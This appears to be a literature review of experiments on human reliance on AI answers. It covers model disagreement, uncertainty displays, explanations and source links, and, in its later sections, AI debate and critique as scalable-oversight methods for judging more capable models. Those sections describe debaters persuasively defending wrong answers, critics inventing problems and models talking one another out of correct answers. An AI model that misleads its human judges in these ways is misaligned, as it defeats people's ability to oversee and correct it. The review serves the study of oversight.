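In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed people who had much more practice and more reason to care. In two tournaments, 23 experienced trivia players formed nine teams and played 24 matches. Before each game, a team chose two AI teammates from a pool of 16 that it knew only by nicknames. The researchers recorded 1,440 decisions. In each one, a team agreed on its own answer, saw each AI's answer with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer.

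The teams' own answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Always picking the right AI when either was right would have given them 77.6%, so the teams were adding knowledge of their own. In 5.5% of cases, they reached a right answer that neither they nor the AIs had given at first.

Teams relied heavily on agreement between the AIs. When both AIs gave the same right answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one of the AIs was right. Agreement is probably better evidence on trivia questions, which have many possible wrong answers, than on the lawyer's yes-or-no questions.

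Agreement sometimes misled teams. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned their own right answer more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall.

The most hopeful result is that teams seemed to learn. When the AIs disagreed and one was right, teams chose the right one 27.1% of the time at the start and 75.0% by the end. With each new game, they had seen more of the AIs' performance, and in the in-person tournament they tended to pick the better AIs as teammates.

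The improvement may have other causes. The tournaments ended in knockout rounds, so the later decisions came disproportionately from stronger teams, and each round had its own theme. The first figure is also far below the 50% expected from choosing between the two AIs at random, so some of the rise may be a recovery from an unusually bad start.

It is also unclear what the teams learned. A researcher used video recordings to note the reasons teams gave for revising an answer. Teams cited agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of cases, their own knowledge in 35.0%, confidence scores in 2.2%, and an AI's reputation in only 2.0%. Choosing by confidence scores worked only about half the time.

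Explanations seemed more useful when they quoted clues from the question. In one match, one AI gave the same answer as the players with 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players switched to the second AI's answer because its explanation quoted the question, and they were right to do so. Across the tournaments, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations quoted clues. But Gor and colleagues didn't vary the explanations at random, so the AIs that quoted clues may simply have been better.

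### Contradictions inside one answer

Sometimes an AI contradicts itself within one answer, and a reader can see the mistake without a second model. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from an imaginary AI called Theta. Half the answers were wrong, and some came with explanations. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves, while none of the explanations for right answers did. In one of the three, Theta answered yes when asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million.

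People accepted 83.3% of the wrong answers that had a consistent explanation, about 73% of those with no explanation, and 69.7% of those that contradicted themselves. A contradiction therefore seems to have removed the persuasiveness that an explanation added, without creating much further doubt. People still accepted most of the wrong answers, even though a quick sum could have shown that they were wrong.

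The contradictions arose by accident and affected only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. Because no right answer contained a contradiction, Kim and colleagues couldn't test whether people would also reject a right answer whose explanation contained a mistake. A real model can easily get the main point right and a detail wrong.

The same experiment provides stronger evidence about links to sources, because the researchers randomly assigned links to answers. Among answers with no explanation, links raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. This raised d′ from −0.33 to 0.15. It started below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. When answers also had an explanation, links had smaller effects in the same directions.

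These gains appeared even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong and people had links, those who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, but some wrote that they had changed their answer because a source contradicted Theta.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in at least four ways that could explain their results.

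| Experiment | Did disagreement mark errors? | Did people learn the results? | Could people check the answer? | Did people answer first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Somewhat, with the best workers | None described | Yes, by reading the review | No |
| *Dissenting Explanations* | No | None described | No | No |
| Tsuchiya and Baba | Yes | Only in practice | No | Yes |
| Mishra and colleagues | No, by design | No | Partly | No |
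| Gor and colleagues | Probably | Yes | Partly, from knowledge | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes, always | None described | Yes | No |

In the experiments with hotel reviews and used cars, disagreement didn't mark errors, so people could improve only by judging the arguments. These experiments provide little evidence about how people would respond to a good warning. A fairer test is the work with decision trees, where three advisers raised accuracy on two tasks. People gained mostly by following the majority when it was strong, which took no skill at judging individual answers. A service could get much the same benefit by combining the answers itself.

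Without feedback, a reviewer can't know how much weight to give a disagreement. It deserves some attention if the model disagrees with 40% of wrong answers and 18% of right ones, but none if the model disagrees with both equally often, and the two cases may look identical on the screen. Trivia players could learn the difference within an afternoon, but the lawyer might not find out for months whether an answer about a cancellation fee was right, and might never find out about most answers. A service could instead show its own record beside each disagreement, for example that 25% of disputed answers turn out to be wrong, but none of these six experiments tried that.

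Being able to check seems to help most. Links to sources improved discrimination in a randomised comparison, and people could use them without knowing anything about the AI's record. The highlighted words in hotel reviews, by contrast, could only make one answer seem more plausible. An objection that names clause 14 is more like a link, because it gives the lawyer something to check. But a chance to check helps little if people don't take it. With the film reviews, the whole text was on the screen, but most people didn't spend long enough on it to read it.

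The effect of answering first is harder to judge. It gives people an independent view to compare with the AI's, and in the trivia matches they used it well. It can also make them stubborn, as in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed. In the trivia matches, one AI's support for a team's wrong answer was often enough to make the team keep it. A unanimous panel would be less likely to mislead a lawyer who writes down an answer before opening the dissent report. But if the models disagree, the lawyer may side with whichever one supports that answer.

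## Experiments that show people how uncertain an AI is

An AI service can also warn a reviewer without a second opinion by stating how unsure the model is of its answer. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this on 404 people. Participants answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine that used hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...". According to *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025), the hedges made people rely less on the AI and improved their performance. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that first-person hedges reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase did.

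People often can't tell from a model's answer how uncertain the model is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' confidence, people estimated accuracy more realistically and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

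### Hedges in the right places

The same hedge can help or mislead people, depending on which answers it accompanies. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) showed this with a puzzle in which one person describes a piece, and GPT-4.1 picks one of 24 similar pieces and places it on a board that the person can't see. 210 people read records of these exchanges and said whether they would accept each move or step in. The model had picked the right piece about 36% of the time.

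One group saw the model's original messages, which often just repeated the instruction. A second group also saw a precise description of the piece the model had picked. For a third group, the researchers used their knowledge of the correct answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For a fourth, they added the same hedges wherever the model's stated uncertainty passed a threshold. The last group saw the original messages and the board. The d′ values in the table are calculated from each group's average rates.

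| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.02 |
| Descriptions | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 |
| Descriptions, hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.98 |
| Descriptions, hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.25 |
| Original messages and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 0.90 |

Descriptions helped on their own because people could compare the piece with the one in the instruction. Well-placed hedges seem to have improved discrimination further, although the evidence for this is weaker. People given both did about as well as those who could see the board.

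The hedges based on the model's uncertainty seem to have undone much of the benefit of the descriptions, though that difference could be due to chance. About 64% of all moves were wrong, and 69% of these hedges fell on wrong moves, so a hedge was only about 1.3 times as likely to appear on a wrong move as on a right one. People still took the hedges seriously, accepting only 49% of the right moves that had one, while people who saw the same moves without hedges accepted 87%.

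This happened even though the model was well calibrated on average. Over all 554 recorded moves, its stated confidence averaged 55% and it was right 53% of the time. But on the moves in this experiment, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.5, so it was no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones. This was partly because the model confused similar pieces. When the researchers surrounded the right piece with look-alikes, the model often switched to one of those and was almost as confident as before.

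The best-performing hedges in the table were placed using an answer key, which no real service has, so that row shows what people could do with an unusually good signal. Participants also only said what they would do, with nothing at stake.

### Marks on words, arguments or whole answers

A hedge covers a whole answer, but some sentences in a long answer can be more reliable than others. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it matters how finely a display breaks down the uncertainty. They gave 192 Americans eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. Most participants had degrees, and none had medical jobs. They could follow links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

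One group saw no display of uncertainty. A second saw a bar with one percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and arguments for or against it, each with its own percentage. The researchers call this "relation-level" uncertainty. The last group saw words shaded red, with darker shading for words the model had given a lower probability. Of the three displays, the diagram is the most like a dissent report, because it could show reasons to doubt the answer.

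| Uncertainty shown | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | d′ | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 | 4.09 |
| Arguments | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 | 3.96 |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 | 4.16 |

Marks on words made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, raising overall agreement from 67% to 73%. The slightly higher d′ is not good evidence of better judgment, because the effect of the AI's correctness on agreement did not differ significantly between groups. When calculated from the unadjusted percentages, d′ is about the same with and without word marks. Accuracy was about 65% in both groups.

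Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word marks reassure people, because a reader who sees a few red words may conclude that the rest is safe. The marks may also be in the wrong places, since a model can give a word a low probability simply because several other words would have worked equally well. An earlier experiment with programmers, which Holstein and colleagues describe, supports this explanation. Highlighting code likely to contain errors made programmers more efficient, but highlighting code the model had given a low probability didn't help.

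People who saw the diagram of arguments agreed with the AI about as often as people who were shown no uncertainty, but they checked its answers less. Clicks on links fell from 0.56 to 0.32 per question, and web searches fell from 0.34 to 0.25. They were also more likely to say they had based their decision on the AI's answer. One participant said there was no need to verify the answer because the tool had summarised the key information. The researchers conclude that people used the diagram as a substitute for checking outside sources.

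People with the diagram searched the web about twice as often when the AI was wrong (0.34 searches per question) as when it was right (0.16), while people with no marks showed no significant difference. The diagram may therefore have saved them some unnecessary searches, but it didn't make them more accurate, and they were less confident in their answers. A lawyer who saw a neat diagram of the arguments about clause 14 might feel that someone had already read the contract.

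Showing a single percentage for the whole answer had the least effect on behaviour. It made people less confident in their own answers but did not significantly change how often they agreed with the AI or checked its answer.

The researchers didn't calibrate any of these percentages against the model's record, because they wanted to test the kind of uncertainty that services could easily show today. Some participants noticed that the AI's certainty didn't match the quality of its answers. Better-calibrated percentages might have led to different results. Each of the three displays also used its own method of estimating uncertainty, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of fineness.

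### Whether people look at the evidence

People check more when the evidence is close at hand. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess eight claims with help from Qwen2.5-14B, a small open-weight model. One claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, people saw the model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two evidence documents they could open on the same page. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

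The researchers chose the claims so that the model was right equally often whether its certainty was high or low. The percentage therefore couldn't help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, but they still used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. Some of the percentages were also confusing. The verdict on the windmill claim was "false" with 31% certainty, which, taken literally, would mean that the claim was probably true.

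People nevertheless judged the verdicts fairly well, using 73.4% of the right ones and 35.7% of the wrong ones (a d′ of about 1). The evidence probably helped. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any, but in the earlier experiment on contradictory answers, most people never clicked a link. Warren and colleagues suggest that people looked more often because the documents were part of the page. To encourage the lawyer to check clause 14, a service could likewise print the clause under the objection.

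Some participants also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the model's uncertainty. The uncertainty explanations listed passages in the evidence that agreed or conflicted with the claim. Both kinds of explanation reduced checking. All the evidence was opened by 83% of people with no explanation, 57% of those who saw reasons for the verdict, and 55% of those who saw reasons for the uncertainty. But d′ was between 0.98 and 1.03 in all three groups, so reading less of the evidence did no measurable harm.

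One reason may be that the explanations quoted the evidence, so people could partly check an answer by reading its explanation. This check only works if the quotations are fair. Warren and colleagues warn that an explanation could persuade people with selective or out-of-context evidence, which would be harder to notice in longer documents.

This experiment provides little evidence on whether words or numbers work better, because everyone saw the number and the written account was added to it. None of the experiments described here expressed the same uncertainty in words to one group and in numbers to another. The best evidence still comes from readers of intelligence forecasts, who understood numbers better than words.

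### When explanations beat probabilities

In one experiment, explanations helped people follow an AI's right answers and correct its wrong ones. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 suggested right answers to six questions and wrong answers to four. The students were split into four groups of 20, and each group saw a different kind of support.

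| Support | Agreed when AI was right | Recovered when AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

"Recovered" means that the student rejected the AI's wrong answer and also found the right one. This is stricter than a corrective override, which includes cases where the student rejects one wrong answer and chooses another, so d′ can't be calculated from these figures. But a student who merely became more trusting should recover less often, and one who merely became more suspicious should agree less often with right answers. Students who saw the AI's explanations recovered and agreed with right answers much more often than those who saw only its answer, which is strong evidence of better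 discrimination. They were also the only group that did better than the AI's own 60%.

Showing students the probabilities had almost the opposite effect. Compared with students who saw only the answer, they agreed with right answers 7.5 points less often and recovered from wrong ones 7.5 points more often. If these differences are not due to chance, the probabilities seem to have made students warier of the AI's answers in general. The probabilities were not calibrated, and ChatGPT-5 often gave very high ones to its wrong answers, so students could hardly use them to find errors.

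Explanations helped here, but in the experiment on contradictory answers they made people accept more wrong ones. A likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the argument. A reader can compare a bad argument with the short passage it is about, but has to look up the facts to check a fluent explanation about the population of Brazil. The prompt also asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on all four options, which could have helped students see the case for an alternative.

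Explanations had no such advantage on visual puzzles. In a separate experiment with 100 students, those who saw a language model's explanations agreed with 84.2% of its right answers and recovered from 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those who saw probabilities agreed with 75.8% of right answers and recovered from 37.5% of wrong ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the probabilities were again uncalibrated and came from a different model. In a smaller experiment with 27 students, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation did not raise accuracy further (48.8%) but made students more confident.

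The LSAT result needs a replication before designers rely on it. Each group had only 20 students, all with backgrounds in science or engineering. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for recovery and for accuracy, which may be a copying error. The gain in accuracy is large, so the whole result is unlikely to be a fluke, but the evidence that students caught more errors is less certain.

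### Spending a limited number of checks

Showing reviewers an AI's uncertainty can help them choose what to check, even if it doesn't help them judge what they find. *U-Lens*, a system by Mei, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), lists the most doubtful claims in a long AI answer in order of priority. It describes what might be wrong with each claim and suggests how to check it. The researchers compared it with a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support.

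One study tested two displays, sentence labels and U-Lens, on 18 people who had to prepare an AI-written text for a teammate and could check only five statements in it. People used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on statements without errors when they had the sentence labels, and 0.13 when they had U-Lens. With U-Lens, they also finished in about 22 minutes instead of 29 and wrote better notes for the teammate.

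Participants' verdicts on the statements they checked were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference that was not significant. The scores are also hard to compare, because a larger share of the statements checked with U-Lens were wrong. Someone who called every statement wrong would have scored about 97% with U-Lens and about 65% with the labels. The experiment is good evidence that U-Lens directed people to errors, but it doesn't show that they became better at recognising errors.

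Both displays used probabilities from a statistical model. The researchers had trained it on about 7,000 claims that another AI with web search had labelled as supported or unsupported. These probabilities were therefore more closely tied to actual errors than the red shading in the experiment on medical questions, which may help explain why pointing to small pieces of text was useful here. Participants had to make five checks, so the experiment can't show whether U-Lens would lead people to check less if they had a choice.

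Participants did let U-Lens decide where to look, which is a subtler kind of substitution. Six of the 18 worried that following its suggestions broke up their reading or gave them a weaker grasp of the whole text. One said that if U-Lens failed to mark a sentence that contained an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". The lawyer could likewise miss errors in undisputed answers by not checking them.

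### Noise and lack of knowledge

Two answers can be equally uncertain for different reasons. A model may have had too few similar examples to answer reliably, or the outcome may vary in ways that no one could predict from the available information. Researchers call the first epistemic uncertainty and the second aleatoric uncertainty. The lawyer might get an uncertain answer because the model had few examples of this type of contract, or because judges differ on how to read one phrase. More examples could reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

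Holstein and colleagues tested whether the reason for an AI's uncertainty changes how much people rely on it. In their first experiment, 80 people estimated house prices, saw a price range from a simulated AI, and estimated again. Half were told that the width of the range reflected noise in the data, and the other half were told it reflected gaps in the AI's knowledge. Everyone had passed a test on what their explanation meant.

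The researchers measured how far people moved from their first estimate toward the middle of the AI's range. They designed the advice so that the middle was further from the true price when the range was wider, which made the stated uncertainty a useful guide. People relied less on wider ranges. Under the fitted model, someone whose first estimate lay outside the range would move about 87% of the way to the middle when the range was narrowest. When it was widest, they would move 57% of the way if the reason for the uncertainty was noise and 42% if it was lack of knowledge. The difference between those last two figures could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and the experiment found no significant overall effect of the reason.

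People whose first estimate lay inside the range moved only about 30% of the way, and the width of the range made little difference. They seem to have taken the range as confirmation that they were right, but a very wide range is weak confirmation because it includes many bad estimates. An AI that reports a lot of uncertainty may therefore leave a reviewer's mistake uncorrected.

Clinicians say they would treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a study of AI systems that prescribe medicines, included a survey that described a case of each kind without using the technical names. About 60% of respondents said the cases needed fundamentally different approaches to review. When the uncertainty came from noise, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15.3% wanted the AI to give no recommendation. When it came from lack of knowledge, 36.9% wanted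 the summary and 46.9% wanted no recommendation.

These preferences suggest when clinicians would welcome something like a dissent report. Most wanted to see the alternatives when the evidence itself supported more than one choice, but many saw less value in a list of options when the model had too little information to choose between them. The preferences don't show that either display would improve prescribing.

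## Experiments with AI debate and critique for human judges

In an AI debate, each of two models defends its own answer and attacks the other's, and a person reads the exchange and decides which is right. This takes much more space than a notice that the models disagree, which can fit on one line. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than the people overseeing them. They reasoned that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, so a judge who couldn't answer a question alone might still recognise the honest side. In a shorter version, one AI criticises another's output, and the person sees both the output and the criticism.

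### How a debate works

Most of the recent experiments with people follow roughly the same steps:

1. The judge reads a question with two possible answers, picks one and states a level of confidence.
2. The researchers assign each answer to a copy of the same model, so one copy has to defend a wrong answer.
3. Each copy writes an opening argument without seeing the other's.
4. In later rounds, each copy replies to what the other has written. Some experiments also let the judge ask questions.
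5. After a fixed number of rounds, often three, the judge answers again.

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer while the judge questions it. They typically have the AI defend the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

Debate is a good test of whether judges can tell which AI arguments to trust. Because an AI argues each side, judges can't become more accurate just by trusting AI more or less. If they improve on their first answers, they have either judged the arguments well or benefited from a second look at the question.

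### Early experiments

The first results were discouraging. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate questions about long reading passages in one or two turns, but this did not make judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judges couldn't see. Judges did better with debates between skilled human debaters than with a single adviser, but debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors with single human advisers happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

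In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debates between language models helped human judges who, again, could not see the underlying text. Accuracy reached up to 88%, and making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges. The advantage shrinks when judges can see the text, so much of the benefit in these experiments probably came from debaters quoting passages the judges could not otherwise read.

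*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and a 2024 OpenAI study in which they helped people find bugs in model-written code. But the critics sometimes invented problems, so a reviewer had to check the critiques as well as the output.

### Debates about COVID-19 claims

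*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which many people already have strong views. The researchers recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and had them judge whether claims were true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. Copies of GPT-4o argued from reference sources and cited them. The researchers collected 448 debate sessions and 448 sessions with a single adviser.

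Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. The study's session counts show how often people changed their minds in each direction.

| Prior beliefs | Support | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers abandoned | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | One adviser | 42% | 36% | 55.9% |
| Mainstream | Debate | 43% | 13% | 71.1% |
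| Sceptical | One adviser | 49% | 25% | 64.3% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 46% | 17% | 69.0% |

Debate corrected wrong answers about as often as a single adviser did, but it helped people keep more of their right answers. Final accuracy was higher with debate by 15.2 percentage points for people with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7 points for sceptics, though only the first difference was statistically significant. Sceptics gained as much from debate as everyone else did (7 points), but they also gained somewhat from the single adviser, so the difference between the two methods was smaller for them.

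Debate also made people's confidence more realistic, though not by much in absolute terms. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with a single adviser. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so people who heard only one side did worse than that.

But the single adviser was wrong about half the time, which no company would accept in a product. People ended up right in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. At those rates, an adviser that was right 70% of the time would have matched debate, and one that was right 90% of the time would have brought people to about 79%. This matters for the lawyer, whose service is right on 75% of disputed answers. A debate that presented both answers as equals would hide that one came from the more reliable model.

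### People and AI judges who start out wrong

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar topics, such as exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. They first asked people a general question about the topic and sorted them by whether their background belief was right or wrong. Each person then answered a more specific question, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered the same question again.

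In the main debate group of 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. People with a wrong background belief improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, while those with a right belief went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither group's improvement was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With a single adviser, accuracy barely changed (51.3% before and 48.8% after), but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

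The main group had unusual room to improve because it started low, but two other groups also read the same kind of debate before a discussion. Across all three groups, 58 of the 167 people who started out wrong (35%) corrected themselves, while 25 of the 157 who started out right (16%) changed to the wrong answer. This is good evidence that reading a debate helped.

The debater on the wrong side may have been too easy to beat, though, because Carro and colleagues required it to stay consistent with a false general claim. In a debate on US aviation policy, one debater cited Concorde's commercial flights and the 1973 American ban on supersonic travel. Its opponent had to argue that there had been nothing to ban because nobody had built reliable supersonic aircraft. A wrong reading of clause 14 could be much more plausible than that argument.

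Combining judges helped a little more. When the researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Live discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after) but made people more confident. These results resemble the one with intelligence analysts, where averaging separate judgments worked well.

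Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In other tests, the researchers planted right or wrong beliefs in the AI judges through their instructions. With a wrong belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

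The paper's title is too sweeping, since some of the AI judges did correct themselves. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the people really held their beliefs, whereas the models had instructions both to answer from an assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to the wrong answer may just have been following the first instruction.

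AI judges can't safely replace human judges, even when the two are about equally accurate. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o judged 69.8% of claims correctly after a debate, almost the same as the human judges, but it agreed with them only 68% of the time.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

People can beat both their own unaided score and the AI's without judging any of the AI's arguments. Suppose a lawyer knows the answers to 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions and guesses on the other 60, for an expected score of 70. An AI answers 75% of each group correctly. If the lawyer answers the 40 and copies the AI on the rest, the lawyer scores 85 but catches none of the AI's 15 errors on those 60 questions. If the AI improves to 95% on each group, the lawyer scores 97 with the same strategy, only two points more than the AI alone.

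Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suspected that this explained part of an influential result. Bowman and colleagues (2022) had found that people who chatted freely with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone, and thought this was partly because people cross-examined the model. Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that on factual questions, people did best when they didn't chat at all. Conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 human turns, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one.

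This fits the answer-or-defer strategy but doesn't prove it, because people may talk longer about harder questions. The pattern didn't appear for questions about long stories that people had no time to finish reading. Few people could have known those answers in advance, so the strategy would have been of little use there.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and half of them also saw an AI-written argument for each of the two answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it scored 69%, and those who also saw the arguments scored 73%. The arguments may have helped slightly, but people would have done at least as well by copying the model.

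The second experiment gave people much more time, about 20 minutes to research each question online. The 106 participants, freelancers in the UK, each worked through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Before researching a question, they saw GPT-4's answer and knew that such answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also got six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

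Participants' final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, while GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After their research, they did no better than if they had accepted every answer. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though less so than in its right ones. When they found no evidence against an answer, many took that as support for it. One participant who couldn't settle a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

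For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions on its lists would lead a layperson toward the right answer. A suggestion to research exceptions to the hearsay rule is also much vaguer than an objection that cites clause 14 and explains why it matters. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against asking reviewers to do general research than against giving them a specific objection.

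Debate needs to be compared with something better than an adviser that is wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published method of this kind that had helped human judges more than consulting a frontier model that gives its own best answer. Neither the COVID-19 study nor the one by Carro and colleagues included that comparison.

### Narrowing a disagreement to one point

Two AIs can try to work out exactly where they differ instead of arguing to win. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, borrowed this idea from human mediation. Two models start with different answers. In each round, they read each other's arguments and look for the "crux", which is the premise, step or sub-question that their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds,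 and then a judge reads the transcript and decides.

All the judges were weak AI models, not people. The results below show average accuracy on 620 expert-level questions where exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer.

| What the AI judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 19.6% |
| A debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Two separate arguments, with no exchange | 57.0% |
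| An attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |
| No judge: the stronger model's first answer | 64.6% |

Resolving the disagreement worked much better than debate, but not as well as taking the stronger model's first answer. The judge had little influence. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, the judge in the detailed analysis, accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. The models sometimes agreed on a wrong answer, partly because one had talked the other out of the right one. This accounted for 36% of GPT-4o's recorded moves.

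The crux is the useful part for a dissent report. In the lawyer's case, the models might agree on everything except whether the notice date in clause 14 has passed, which the lawyer could settle by checking the contract and a calendar. A service could ask its models to find the crux without asking them to agree, then show it beside their original answers. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this. The method helped their weakest judges most, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate. It is unclear whether a human reviewer would be more like the weaker judges or the stronger ones.

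### One critique instead of a debate

Elasky and colleagues studied debate as a source of training labels. Developers often train a model by rewarding outputs that a judge marks as good, so if the judge accepts wrong outputs, the model learns to produce more of them. In their setup, one model proposes a solution, a critic can agree or disagree with it, and a weaker AI judge marks it right or wrong. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles, where the researchers could check every solution automatically.

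In three of five pairings of models, debate helped judges in the way a dissent report should help a reviewer. Judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions than when they heard only from the proposer, and rejected correct ones about as often. In the other two pairings, debate had no measurable effect.

Unlike the others, the successful pairings combined a critic that was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones with a judge that checked the critique instead of just summarising it. One of the unsuccessful judges, gpt-oss-20B, checked the solution in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. People who saw a diagram of an AI's arguments also did less checking of their own, so this failure may not be limited to AI judges. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

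Rounds of rebuttal after the critic's first message added almost no benefit. If the same is true of people, a dissent report needs only one good objection, which would save reviewers a lot of reading. Judges in the COVID-19 study spent about 11 minutes on each claim. At that rate, the lawyer would need 44 hours to review debates on all 240 disputed answers.

### What arguments add to a notice of disagreement

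None of these experiments compared a debate with a bare notice that two models disagree. In the debates with assigned sides, such a notice would have given people no information, because the AIs disagreed about every question. People's answers must therefore have improved because of the arguments or because people reconsidered, but those who reconsidered after hearing a single adviser did not improve.

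Arguments can help by giving the judge a fact or quotation to check, as they did in the experiments with hidden texts, or by letting the judge compare the two sides without checking anything. Carro and colleagues told people not to look anything up, but they still improved, perhaps because the honest side could offer specific facts, such as Concorde's flights, that its opponent could only deny. In the COVID-19 study, debaters pointed to conflicting evidence on 67% of claims, while single advisers did so on 43–56%.

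Checking the contract is safer than comparing arguments, because an AI can invent a specific fact but can't change what clause 14 says. A service could also automatically check that each quotation appears in the contract before the lawyer sees it, though that wouldn't catch quotations taken out of context.

These debates also show that an objection can be useful even when researchers assign it, a more encouraging result than those from experiments on devil's advocates in human groups. Judges in a debate know that both sides are arguing assigned positions, so they can't compare a sincere opponent with an insincere one.

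### When the wrong side is persuasive

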